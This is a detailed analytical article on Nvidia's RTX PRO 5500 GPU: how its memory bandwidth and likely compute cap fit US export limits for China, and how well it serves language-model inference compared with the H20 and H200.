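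Spending figures from 2025 understate what the companies wanted to buy. Tencent told investors that its 2025 capital spending would fall short of plan because it could not get enough AI chips. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November 2025 that the company could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, roughly half of it on AI processors.

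Prices also changed direction. In May 2024 Alibaba's cloud business cut the price of one Qwen model by 97% in a price war with ByteDance and others. In March 2026 it announced increases of up to 34% for AI computing, citing rising demand and higher supply costs. A cloud company has more reason to raise prices when it can't add servers cheaply and already has more customers than its machines can serve.

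The companies could also rent Nvidia's best accelerators in data centers outside China, because US rules restricted exports of the chips more tightly than remote access to them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Renting abroad helped less with inference for users in China, because Chinese law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad and the distance delays every answer. Renting was also becoming harder by late 2026. Besides the US rule that Tencent discussed that November, Nvidia's cloud partners faced a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

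### The return to graphics cards

By summer 2026 Chinese buyers were paying high prices for hardware they would once have ignored. James (2026) reports in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that servers with Nvidia's A100, an accelerator from 2020, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were adapting gaming cards for AI. James links the rise to a crackdown on smugglers and a freeze at Chinese customs.

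Tom's Hardware, citing the same Financial Times article, reports that Chinese technology companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs to make up for the shortage of AI computing power. Industry insiders called the purchases a sign of how much the companies still relied on US hardware. The regulator's September 2025 instruction had therefore not ended the use of such cards for AI.

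Nvidia had meanwhile stopped making the RTX 6000D, and its price in China had doubled, according to Kwon. Doubling from 50,000 yuan would put it at about 100,000 yuan ($14,000). The end of production probably contributed to the increase, since buyers could get only the cards already in circulation.

More expensive memory was another likely cause. In July, Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China*, reported that the rising cost of GDDR7 was pushing up graphics card prices in China and that shops were stockpiling cards. Prices also rose outside China. By August Nvidia had raised the price of the full RTX PRO 6000 to $16,000, nearly double its launch price, because of a memory shortage that TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000* attributes to AI. The RTX 6000D might have become much more expensive even without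 a shortage of accelerators in China.

In 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent thought $7,000 was too much for an RTX 6000D, but in 2026 they ordered millions of cards with similar performance at about $11,400 each.

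## September 2026: the RTX PRO 5500 and how it fits under the US limits

Nvidia put the RTX PRO 5500 on its website around September 14, 2026. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, knew of no press release or formal announcement, only a product page listing the main specifications. Lilly pointed out that the hardware belongs near the top of the range, although the name suggests a mid-range card between the RTX PRO 5000 and the RTX PRO 6000.

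### Specifications

The card uses GB202, the largest chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation of graphics processors. GB202 has 192 processing blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each contains 128 CUDA cores, which do general arithmetic, and four tensor cores, which multiply the tables of numbers that make up AI models. Few chips this large leave the factory without a fault, so Nvidia switches off some blocks and sells the chip in several grades. The RTX PRO 6000 has 188 active blocks, the RTX 6000D has 156 and the RTX PRO 5000 has 110, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. The RTX PRO 5500 has 170, the same as the RTX 5090 gaming card, so both have 21,760 CUDA cores.

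The RTX PRO 5500 differs from the gaming card, the RTX 5090, mainly in its memory. It has 84 GB of GDDR7, 2.6 times as much as the RTX 5090, but reads it 22% more slowly, at 1,398 GB/s. The memory also has error correction, storing extra check bits so that the card can find and repair a bit that flips by accident.

An owner can also split the card into two isolated 42 GB halves, each with its own memory, cache and cores, so that two users or models can share it without slowing each other down. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила ускоритель RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Workstation Edition* (2026) lists a PCIe 5.0 connection and a maximum power of 600 watts. That is the same as the RTX PRO 6000 and twice as much as the RTX PRO 5000.

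The table compares the card with the other Nvidia products in this story. The interconnect figures count traffic in both directions.

| Product | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 | PCIe, 128 | No published figure found |
| RTX 6000D | 84 GB GDDR7 | 1,398 | PCIe, 128 | No published figure found |
| RTX PRO 5000 (72 GB) | 72 GB GDDR7 | 1,344 | PCIe, 128 | 4,100 to 4,300 |
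| RTX 5090 | 32 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | PCIe, 128 | 6,700 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB GDDR7 | 1,792 | PCIe, 128 | 8,000 |
| H20 | 96 GB HBM | 4,000 | NVLink, 900 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 141 GB HBM | 4,800 | NVLink, 900 | 15,832 |
| B300 | 288 GB HBM | 8,000 | NVLink, 1,800 | Over 50,000 |

### The memory layout

The card has 28 memory modules of 3 GB each, mounted on both sides of the circuit board, an arrangement that Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory*, compared to a sandwich. A GDDR7 module normally has 32 data lines to the processor. Two modules mounted back to back can share one set of 32 lines, which doubles the capacity without adding bandwidth. Twenty-eight modules make 14 such pairs, so the card should have 14 × 32, or 448, data lines, known as a 448-bit bus.

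To carry 1,398 GB/s, each line has to transfer about 25 gigabits per second (1,398 × 8 ÷ 448 = 24.96).

The board maker PNY lists a 416-bit bus instead, probably by mistake, and ServerNews repeats that figure. A bus of that width has room for only 13 pairs, or 26 modules, which would hold 78 GB at 3 GB each. Lilly suggested that Nvidia might be mixing 3 GB and 4 GB modules, or that PNY had made a typing error and meant 448. Twenty 3 GB modules and six 4 GB modules would also make 84 GB, but that mixture would contradict the count of 28 modules. Nvidia's other large workstation cards also use modules of a single size. For example, the 72 GB RTX PRO 5000 has 24 modules on a 384-bit bus, according to ITdaily's *NVIDIA Launches RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell GPU with 72 GB GDDR7 Memory*.

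### Memory bandwidth

The RTX PRO 5500 has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. According to press reports, Nvidia needs an export license for cards whose memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 GB/s, or whose memory and connection bandwidth together reach 1,700 GB/s. The card's PCIe connection brings its total to about 1,526 GB/s, well below the combined limit.

Outsiders cannot check these limits, but Nvidia knows the terms of its letter and has now given two cards in a row a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. This is indirect evidence that the reported limit of 1,400 GB/s is correct and still in force.

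### Computing power

The published limit on total processing performance (TPP) is harder to check because Nvidia usually advertises the AI speed of its workstation cards in "AI TOPS", or trillions of operations per second. According to NVIDIA's (2026) datasheet for the RTX PRO 5000, this figure is for 4-bit calculations "with sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed but that the US rules disregard. The TPP is therefore half the advertised figure multiplied by the bit length, four.

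NVIDIA lists 4,000 AI TOPS for the RTX PRO 6000, which gives a TPP of 8,000 (4,000 ÷ 2 × 4). For the RTX PRO 5000, it lists 2,064 on its product page and 2,142 in a blog post about the 72 GB version. Those figures give a TPP of about 4,100 or 4,300, both below the limit of 4,800.

ServerNews and 中华网's *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026) list Nvidia's specifications for the RTX PRO 5500 in detail, including the video decoders, but give no AI speed, so the card's TPP can only be estimated.

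If the RTX PRO 5500 ran its tensor cores at full speed, its TPP would be far above the limit of 4,800. The RTX 5090, which has the same number of active cores, has a TPP of about 6,700, based on the 3,352 AI TOPS Nvidia advertises. Scaling down the RTX PRO 6000 from 188 active blocks to 170 gives an estimate of about 7,200. To stay below the limit, the RTX PRO 5500 has to be about 30% slower at AI calculations than its core count suggests, with less than 2,400 AI TOPS.

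Nvidia has done this before with the same chip. In January 2025 it introduced the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China with all 21,760 of the RTX 5090's active cores but only 2,375 AI TOPS, which gives it a TPP of 4,750. Nvidia had slowed only the tensor cores, so the card lost little performance in games. After the US restricted memory bandwidth that April, Nvidia released a second version with the same AI speed, less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s. A card like the RTX PRO 5500, with a full set of cores, limited AI speed and a bandwidth just below 1,400 GB/s, would be a natural next step.

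Reuters called the card "export-compliant" in October, and *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보* (정, 2026) still described it in December as meeting US export rules. These descriptions make a cap on AI speed likely but don't prove it, because Nvidia could in theory sell an uncapped workstation card under the advance-notice procedure. However, Nvidia made slower versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 for China instead of using that procedure, which would be a risky basis for selling millions of cards.

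A cap would also affect buyers elsewhere, unless Nvidia sells different versions of the card under the same name. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* describes the card's performance as comparable to the RTX 5090's, but that may be true for graphics and not for AI. Independent tests of the tensor cores could settle the question.

### Performance density

GB202 covers about 750 square millimetres, although the database entry *NVIDIA RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell Specs* gives 762. Switching off cores or slowing them down does not change this area, so it reduces the card's TPP and its density (TPP per square millimetre) in the same proportion.

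The density matters only if the card counts as a data-center product. The next table shows what the rules would require for a GB202 card at four levels of computing power, assuming a chip area of 750 square millimetres.

| GB202 card | TPP | Density | If made for workstations | If made for data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as the RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 8.9 | Advance notice | License |
| As fast as the RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | No requirement | License |
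| As fast as the RTX PRO 5000 | 4,300 | 5.7 | No requirement | Advance notice |
| As fast as the H20 | 2,368 | 3.2 (rounded up) | No requirement | No requirement |

If Nvidia has capped the RTX PRO 5500's TPP just below 4,800, as it did with the RTX 5090 D, the card would need a license as a data-center product because its density would be above the limit of 5.92. It would avoid the license requirement only if its TPP were below about 4,440 (5.92 × 750), and Nvidia would still have to notify the government before each sale. Using the larger area of 762 square millimetres raises that threshold to about 4,510 but does not change any result in the table.

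Under these rules, Nvidia would have to cut a GB202 card's TPP below 2,400, roughly a third of what the chip can do, to sell it for data centers without a license or a notice. A workstation card can have about twice that TPP and still need neither.

A license would also be hard to get. The January 2026 rule that made H200 exports possible requires a product to have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and the RTX PRO 5500 came out eight months later. Nvidia could argue that the GB202 chip itself was already on sale. If officials rejected that argument, the card would face the presumption of denial, and even if they accepted it, the rule's testing requirement and volume cap would still apply.

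### Workstation or data center?

Whether the card escapes the data-center limits depends on how Nvidia designed and marketed it. Nvidia calls this version the "Workstation Edition", and it has many workstation features, including four monitor sockets and hardware for encoding and decoding video. Those features don't settle the question, because Nvidia's comparison of the RTX PRO 6000 versions lists four monitor sockets on the Server Edition too.

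The cards differ more clearly in their marketing. Nvidia describes the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition as a data-center platform in the first lines of its datasheet, and HP lists it under "Data Center GPUs". Nvidia would find it very hard to claim the exclusion for that card, even if it reduced the TPP below 4,800.

Nvidia's description of the RTX PRO 5500 falls somewhere in between. According to 中华网, Nvidia says it designed the card specifically for rack-mounted workstations, for teams that need a lot of computing power for AI agents, physical simulation and graphics. A rack-mounted workstation has the parts of a powerful desktop computer in the flat case of a server. Companies typically keep several together in a server room, and engineers or designers connect to them from their desks. Many are therefore in data centers, even though they are used as workstations.

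Two of the card's features would help a cloud company that wanted to fill servers with it. Nvidia offers the card with air or liquid cooling, and TechRadar describes the air-cooled version as a blower. A blower pushes hot air out through the back of the machine instead of spreading it around the inside, so several cards can sit close together. The card can also be divided between two users, which is more useful in a shared machine than under one person's desk.

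A strict official could therefore argue that a card made for racks is meant for data centers. Nvidia's best reply would be that it made the card for engineering and artistic work, wherever the computers are. That is plausible, but the argument would be weaker if Nvidia knowingly sold most of the cards to three cloud companies.

### The limit on supercomputers

The separate license requirement for supercomputers in China applies even to a correctly classified workstation card. For 32-bit numbers, the threshold is 200 quadrillion operations a second within about 1,200 cubic metres, the size of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

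HP lists the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, which has 24,064 cores, at 117.3 trillion operations a second for this kind of calculation. The RTX PRO 5500 has 21,760 cores, so at the same clock speed it would perform about 106 trillion. At that rate, roughly 1,900 cards would reach the limit. Together they would draw a little over one megawatt, a modest amount for a modern data center.

A company with a million of these cards could easily have more than 1,900 in one hall. Whether they would be a supercomputer depends on what counts as a single system. If each server runs its own copy of a model and rarely communicates with the others, the company can reasonably say it has many small systems. That argument is harder if the company connects thousands of cards for one training run. Nvidia's customers may therefore have a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to use the cards mainly for inference.

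### Did Nvidia design the card for China?

The RTX PRO 5500 most clearly resembles the RTX 6000D, a card for the Chinese market. Stan writes that Nvidia had cut down the 6000D to meet US rules. The two cards have the same memory capacity and bandwidth, and according to Tom's Hardware, they are the only 84 GB graphics cards Nvidia has ever launched. The RTX PRO 5500 has 14 more active blocks, but on paper it otherwise looks much like a successor to the 6000D.

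Unlike the RTX 6000D, the RTX PRO 5500 is also on sale outside China. In November, TechRadar found it listed by SHI Government Solutions, a US reseller. Nvidia describes the card as being for professional work and does not present it as a product for China.

Nvidia has ordinary commercial reasons to make such a card. Tom's Hardware says its 84 GB of memory fills the gap between the 72 GB of the RTX PRO 5000 and the 96 GB of the RTX PRO 6000. The card also lets Nvidia use GB202 chips with too many faults for the RTX PRO 6000 in a professional product. A bandwidth below the 1,400 GB/s limit is not suspicious in itself, because the RTX PRO 5000 is also below it, and Nvidia introduced that card in March 2025, before the government sent the letters.

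These explanations do not account for the speed of the memory. The RTX PRO 5000, the RTX PRO 6000 and the RTX 5090 all transfer 28 gigabits per second on each data line. At that speed, a 448-bit bus would have given the RTX PRO 5500 a bandwidth of 1,568 GB/s. Even 25 gigabits per second would have been too fast, because it gives exactly 1,400 GB/s and the reported limit applies to chips with "at least" that much. Nvidia set the memory just under 25 gigabits per second. Even if PNY's 416-bit bus were correct, the usual speed would have produced 1,456 GB/s, so Nvidia would still have had to slow the memory to get below the limit.

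Nvidia almost certainly chose the card's memory bandwidth so that it could sell the card in China. The bandwidth is 2 GB/s below the limit, as it was on the RTX 6000D. Slower memory might be cheaper or easier to find during a shortage, but that would not explain why Nvidia stopped so close to the limit. If tests show that the tensor cores are also capped just below a TPP of 4,800, any other explanation will be hard to support.

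It is less certain that Nvidia saw China as the card's main market. Nvidia may have kept the card within the US limits so that it could sell one version worldwide instead of making a separate one for China, particularly after its previous Chinese version sold poorly. It may have expected Chinese design studios and engineering firms to buy the card, and not foreseen orders for millions from internet companies.

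Nvidia is allowed to design products to stay below the limits, as it has done since 2022. But if it designed this card specifically for Chinese data centers, the exclusion for chips not designed for data centers would no longer apply, and a card capped just below 4,800 would need a license because of its performance density.

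## The AI work the card can and cannot do

The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 GB of memory, which it reads at 1,398 GB/s, and Nvidia has probably capped its total processing performance (TPP) just below 4,800. That gives it about 30% of the H200's memory bandwidth and computing power. It calculates up to twice as fast as the H20 but reads its memory only about a third as fast. How well it suits a job depends on whether the job needs computing power or memory bandwidth more, and on how many cards the job has to spread across.

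There still seem to be no independent AI tests of the card, so the best evidence comes from simple arithmetic and tests of the RTX PRO 6000, which uses the same chip.

### Prefill and decode

A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the prompt. The GPU has all the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can process thousands of them in one pass and apply each parameter it fetches from memory to all of them. Prefill speed therefore depends mainly on computing power.

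In the second stage, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. The GPU must fetch the parameters again for each new token and does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth limits the speed.

*Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) measured both stages on the server version of the RTX PRO 6000. While reading a prompt of about 32,000 tokens, one card performed 489 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 49% of its theoretical maximum. During decode with 37 users, it read 1,480 GB/s from memory, or 93% of this version's maximum of 1,600 GB/s.

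These measurements let us estimate how long prefill takes on the RTX PRO 5500. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so a 10,000-token prompt takes a 70-billion-parameter model about 1,400 trillion operations. A TPP of 4,800 allows 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If the card reaches half that rate, it processes the prompt in just under five seconds.

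### Number formats

Developers can store a model's parameters with 16, 8 or 4 bits each. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Halving the size also doubles the maximum decode speed, because the GPU has half as much to read for each token. Rounding the parameters to fewer bits can make the answers worse, so developers often keep the more sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. The Hugging Face model card for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, lists 4 bits for the bulk of the model and 8 bits for most of the rest.

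Shorter numbers also speed up prefill if the chip can calculate with them directly. With a TPP of 4,800, the card could perform 1,200 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, twice as many as at 8 bits. Unlike Blackwell chips, the older H20 and H200 can't calculate with numbers shorter than 8 bits. The H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, so with a model that tolerates 4-bit arithmetic, the RTX PRO 5500 would have 60% of the H200's prefill speed instead of 30%.

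Many "4-bit" models don't bring this benefit. Storing their parameters at 4 bits saves memory and bandwidth, but it doesn't save arithmetic, because the GPU expands the parameters to 16 bits before multiplying.

### The KV cache

A model uses all the earlier tokens to choose the next one. To avoid processing them again each time, every layer saves two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, in a store called the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each user needs a separate one.

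Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, uses 328 kilobytes of memory per token at 16 bits, based on figures from Jiang and colleagues. A 10,000-token conversation would take up 3.3 GB.

Agents have much longer conversations than that. Jiang and colleagues analyzed 4,265 coding-agent sessions, in which the median step added 875 tokens to almost 119,000 earlier ones and produced 214 tokens of output. With the Llama model, the cache for those earlier tokens would take up 39 GB.

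A company can move such a cache to the server's ordinary memory while the agent waits for a program to run or a person to reply. Bringing 39 GB back over PCIe takes about 0.6 seconds. If the company deleted the cache instead, an RTX PRO 5500 would need almost a minute to process the tokens again.

Newer models need less cache. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, some layers of DeepSeek V4 Pro combine the cache entries of every four tokens into one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a further large reduction. Such designs help an 84 GB card more than a 288 GB accelerator, because the card runs out of memory sooner.

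### A 70-billion-parameter model on one card

At 4 bits, the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 35 GB. The card can read them 1,398 ÷ 35 = 40 times a second, so a single user can get at most 40 tokens a second. On an H200 the limit is 4,800 ÷ 35 = 137.

The parameters leave 49 GB free. At 328 kilobytes per token, that is enough for about 150,000 tokens of context, or 300,000 if the cache stores each value in 8 bits. The actual limit is somewhat lower because the software also needs a few gigabytes.

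A company would rarely give one user a whole card. It would use batching, in which the GPU produces a token for each of many users every time it reads the parameters. Suppose each user has a context of 4,000 tokens, stored in a 1.3 GB cache. With one user, the card reads about 36 GB per step and can produce 38 tokens a second. With 32 users, it reads the parameters once and all 32 caches, a total of 77 GB per step. Each user then gets 18 tokens a second, which is still several times faster than most people read, and the card produces about 580 tokens a second in total, 15 times as many as with one user.

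Operators can choose how to balance speed for each user against the output of each GPU. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one setup in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut the output of each GPU from 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

The next table compares three products running the 70-billion-parameter model. The figures are theoretical limits, except for prefill, which is calculated at half the maximum 8-bit speed. The last column assumes that users, each with 4,000 tokens of context, together fill all the remaining memory.

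| Product | Reading a 10,000-token prompt | Tokens per second, one user | Room for context (tokens) | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 5500 (if capped) | 4.7 s | 40 | 150,000 | 620 |
| H20 | 9.5 s | 114 | 186,000 | 1,930 |
| H200 | 1.4 s | 137 | 323,000 | 2,750 |

The H200 produces more than four times the total output of the RTX PRO 5500. That lead is larger than its lead in bandwidth because its bigger memory lets it serve more users at once. The H20 is also much faster at decode, but it takes twice as long as the RTX PRO 5500 to read the prompt.

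### A very large model on many cards

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its parameters belong to separate sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model uses 49 billion parameters in total to process each token.

At 4 bits the model fills at least 800 GB, so the parameters alone need ten RTX PRO 5500s. The parts stored at 8 bits and the users' caches need more room. A typical server holds eight cards with 672 GB in total, so a company would probably use two servers and 16 cards. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, so a single server can hold the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, whose parameters the company released in August 2026, is larger. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion for each token. At 4 bits it would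 need at least 15 RTX PRO 5500s.

The most common way to divide a model within a server is tensor parallelism. Each card holds a slice of every layer and calculates part of the result, and the cards then add their parts together, usually twice per layer. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 61 layers, so the cards have to exchange data 122 times for every token.

DeepSeek's earlier V3 model represents each token between layers as 7,168 numbers. If V4 Pro does the same, with 16 bits per number, each exchange combines 14 kilobytes of results per token, or 1.7 megabytes over all 122 exchanges. Each card sends nearly twice that much, because the cards first add up their partial results and then distribute the totals.

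PCIe carries about 63 GB/s in each direction, while the H200's NVLink carries 450 GB/s. The table shows the minimum time for reading memory and for moving data between cards. Calculation times are based on half the maximum 8-bit speed. Transfer times are based on PCIe connecting all 16 cards directly, which is generous because traffic between two servers has to cross a network.

| Task | 16 RTX PRO 5500s over PCIe | 8 H200s over NVLink |
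|---|---|---|
| One token for one user: reading memory | 1.1 ms | 0.6 ms |
| One token for one user: moving data | 0.05 ms | 0.01 ms |
| One token for each of 256 users: reading memory | 36 ms | 21 ms |
| One token for each of 256 users: moving data | 13 ms | 1.7 ms |
| A 10,000-token prompt: calculating | 0.2 s | 0.12 s |
| A 10,000-token prompt: moving data | 0.5 s | 0.07 s |

The cards spend much longer reading memory when they serve 256 users, because the users' tokens go to different experts and the cards have to read nearly the whole model at each step.

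The slow PCIe link slows prefill the most. The 16 workstation cards have plenty of computing power to process the prompt, but they would spend more than twice as long moving data as calculating. During decode with many users, PCIe adds about a third to the time for each token, while NVLink adds less than a tenth.

A single user's exchanges carry very little data, but each one has a startup delay. Jiang and colleagues timed a small exchange among eight RTX PRO 6000s at 257 microseconds, using ordinary network software to represent slow connections between servers. With 122 such exchanges per token, the delays alone would limit a user to about 32 tokens a second. The same exchange took 21 microseconds among eight chips from Tenstorrent, which builds fast network links into its chips. Specialized network equipment can bring the delay between Nvidia servers well below 257 microseconds, at extra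 cost.

Pipeline parallelism avoids most of this traffic. Each card holds a few complete layers and passes its result to the next card. With 16 cards, a token's 14 kilobytes cross a link only 15 times. But each token must go through every card in turn, so adding cards doesn't make any one answer faster. To keep every card busy, a company would need 16 batches in progress at once. With 256 users in each batch, each user would get fewer than two tokens a second, which is acceptable for summarizing a million documents overnight but not for a chatbot.

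With expert parallelism, the experts are on different cards, and the system sends each token to the cards that hold the experts it needs. This avoids cutting each expert into slices, but a token may have to travel to several cards and back in every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) removed a limit on how many servers a token's experts could be spread across. Removing it helps a company with a fast network more than one with two servers full of workstation cards.

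The H200 would also give more output for the money, if a company could buy it freely. Sixteen RTX PRO 5500s cost about $180,000 at list price. Eight H200s cost about $280,000 at the $35,000 each that Jiang and colleagues use, but they would serve the 256 users more than twice as fast, based on the figures in the table.

### Measured results

The most direct comparisons come from CloudRift, a company that rents out GPUs, including the RTX PRO 6000. *RTX PRO 6000 vs Datacenter GPUs* (Trifonov, 2025) tested GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model that fits on one card at 4 bits, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. One RTX PRO 6000 handled 3,140 tokens a second, compared with 2,987 for one H100. The RTX card's larger memory, 96 GB against 80 GB, is a more likely reason for the difference than Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic, which Trifonov credits in part. The model was in AWQ, a format that normally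 uses 4 bits only for storage.

*Blackwell Dominates* (Trifonova, 2026) repeated the comparison on eight-GPU servers, using prompts and answers of 8,000 tokens. The three models needed one, four and eight GPUs. Trifonova loaded as many copies of the model as each server could hold, then increased the number of simultaneous requests until some began to time out. The table gives tokens per second for the whole server, counting both tokens read and tokens written.

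| Model and arrangement | RTX PRO 6000 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, eight copies on one GPU each | 2,291 | 2,556 | 5,463 | 9,675 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, two copies on four GPUs each | 1,603 | 2,329 | 4,263 | 6,438 |
| GLM-4.6, one copy on eight GPUs | 1,652 | 2,834 | 5,588 | 8,037 |

The H200 server was 2.4 times as fast as the workstation cards when each GPU ran its own copy of the model, and 3.4 times as fast when all eight worked together. Trifonov tested shorter requests and found that the H200 server was nearly twice as fast with separate copies and almost four times as fast with one large model.

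The costs follow the same pattern. Trifonova estimated the cost of owning and running each GPU, including electricity and loss of value. With separate copies of the small model, a million tokens cost $0.90 on the RTX PRO 6000 and $0.84 on the H200. With the large model, which needed all eight GPUs, a million tokens cost $1.25 on the RTX PRO 6000 and $0.82 on the H200. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Performance per Dollar* estimates hourly costs of $0.68 for the RTX PRO 6000 and $1.22 for the H200. Combined with Trifonova's speeds, these estimates give the H200 a larger advantage. Each token costs about a quarter less on the H200 for the small model and about half as much for the large one. A company that could choose freely would therefore have little reason to prefer workstation cards for language models.

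The RTX PRO 5500 should be slower than the RTX PRO 6000 in all these tests. It has 22% less memory bandwidth than the workstation version of the 6000 and, if Nvidia has capped it, at least 40% less computing power. The RTX PRO 5000 has similar bandwidth and computing power to the 5500. *RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell vs RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell*, which draws on another rental company's servers, found the 5000 33% slower than the 6000 when serving many requests at once. The 5500 is likely to do slightly better, perhaps 25% to 30% slower than the 6000. A single card would then be somewhat slower than an H100.

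The RTX PRO 5500's large memory should help it outperform the RTX 5090 gaming card. In CloudRift's *GPU Benchmarks for LLM Inference*, one RTX PRO 6000 handled 8,425 tokens a second with a 30-billion-parameter model, and one RTX 5090 handled 4,570. The two cards have the same memory bandwidth and similar computing power, so most of the difference probably comes from the RTX PRO 6000's larger memory, which lets it serve more users at once. In one user's test, reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 96GB RTX PRO 6000 Matches Four RTX 5090s*, one RTX PRO 6000 produced 119 tokens a second with a 230-billion-parameter model compressed to about 3 bits per parameter, and four RTX 5090s produced 121.

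Dividing a model among more cards than it needs usually wastes them. Jiang and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model on one, two, four and eight RTX PRO 6000s. Output per dollar was highest with two cards and 24% lower with eight, when communication took up half of each decode step. One of the paper's four authors works for Tenstorrent, whose chips the paper promotes as an alternative, but *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) also found small gains on Nvidia's B200 and B300 accelerators. Spreading a model of that size over eight of either raised total output by only 12% to 30%, even with NVLink. Running eight separate copies uses the hardware far better.

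Researchers disagree about how to divide a model that needs many cards. Trifonov tried pipeline parallelism on the RTX PRO 6000s and found it slower than tensor parallelism. *PipeMax* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that pipeline parallelism is the better basis for servers without NVLink, but that ordinary software uses it badly. Each card works on one batch at a time while the caches of all the other batches sit unused in its memory. The PipeMax system moves those caches to the server's main memory and brings them back just before the card needs them, which leaves room for larger batches. On servers with eight RTX 5090s or eight of Nvidia's L20 cards, it produced up to 2.45 times as much output as standard tensor parallelism. The tests covered only work for which no user was waiting, so they conflict less with Trifonov's result than they first appear to.

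### Which workloads suit the card

Small and medium chat models suit the card best. A model that runs on one or two cards barely uses the slow link, and a company can add capacity by running more copies. Tencent's Hy4 flash would take up 112 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so two cards could hold it with 56 GB to spare. It uses only 12 billion parameters per token, or about 6 GB, so memory bandwidth would limit it less than its total size suggests. Two copies of a smaller model can share a card, one in each 42 GB half.

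This category may also be growing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model's base version, before training as an assistant, performs about as well as V4 Pro's base version while using at most 16 billion parameters per token instead of 49 billion. If smaller models can handle more requests, a company can send those requests to workstation cards and keep its accelerators for the rest.

Cards running separate copies are also easy to rent out in small numbers. Weimob, a Chinese commerce and marketing services company, plans to install about 5,000 RTX PRO 5500s and lease out the ones it doesn't need, according to The News International's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

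Prefill comes second. A company could use RTX PRO 5500s to read prompts, then send the KV caches to H20s or Huawei accelerators, which have the memory bandwidth to generate the answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, reading a 10,000-token prompt takes nearly five seconds, and moving the resulting 3.3 GB cache over PCIe takes about 0.05 seconds. Nvidia applied similar reasoning to the Rubin CPX, a prefill processor it announced in September 2025 with GDDR7 memory instead of HBM.

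Some evidence suggests that separating the stages helps. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* reports that Nvidia measured an increase of nearly 50% in output per GPU. However, both stages ran on the same type of accelerator, and the system also had more GPUs connected by NVLink than the one Nvidia compared it with. Combining Nvidia cards with Chinese accelerators would be harder, because the software for both has to handle the cache in the same way. The arrangement also helps less with agents, which mostly reuse text already in the cache, and with very large models, because PCIe slows their prefill the most.

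The card also suits image and video generation. Most image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture in a series of passes. Each pass works on thousands of small patches at once, so the work resembles prefill and depends mainly on computing power. The models are often small enough for one card. Spheron, another rental company, puts two popular ones, SDXL and Flux.1 Dev, at about 10 and 23 GB. The card has three hardware video encoders, which the H200 lacks, so it can compress a finished clip without using its main cores.

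Image generation ranks below chat and prefill because a cap on the tensor cores would slow it fully, and large memory would do less to compensate. Video is more demanding, since a few seconds contain many times as many patches as a picture. Splitting one clip among several cards to finish it sooner would again be limited by the slow link between them. A service can avoid this by giving each card a different clip, if its customers will wait longer.

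Embedding models, which turn text or a picture into a list of numbers that a search engine can compare, would rank higher on their own. They are usually small and have no decode stage, because they only read their input. The recommendation systems that choose videos and advertisements for Douyin or WeChat users are less suitable. They store a list of numbers for every user and item, in tables that can run to terabytes. Each request needs a few scattered entries, which may be on other cards or in the server's main memory, so the system spends much of its time fetching data over PCIe. The calculations that follow are modest and suit the card well.

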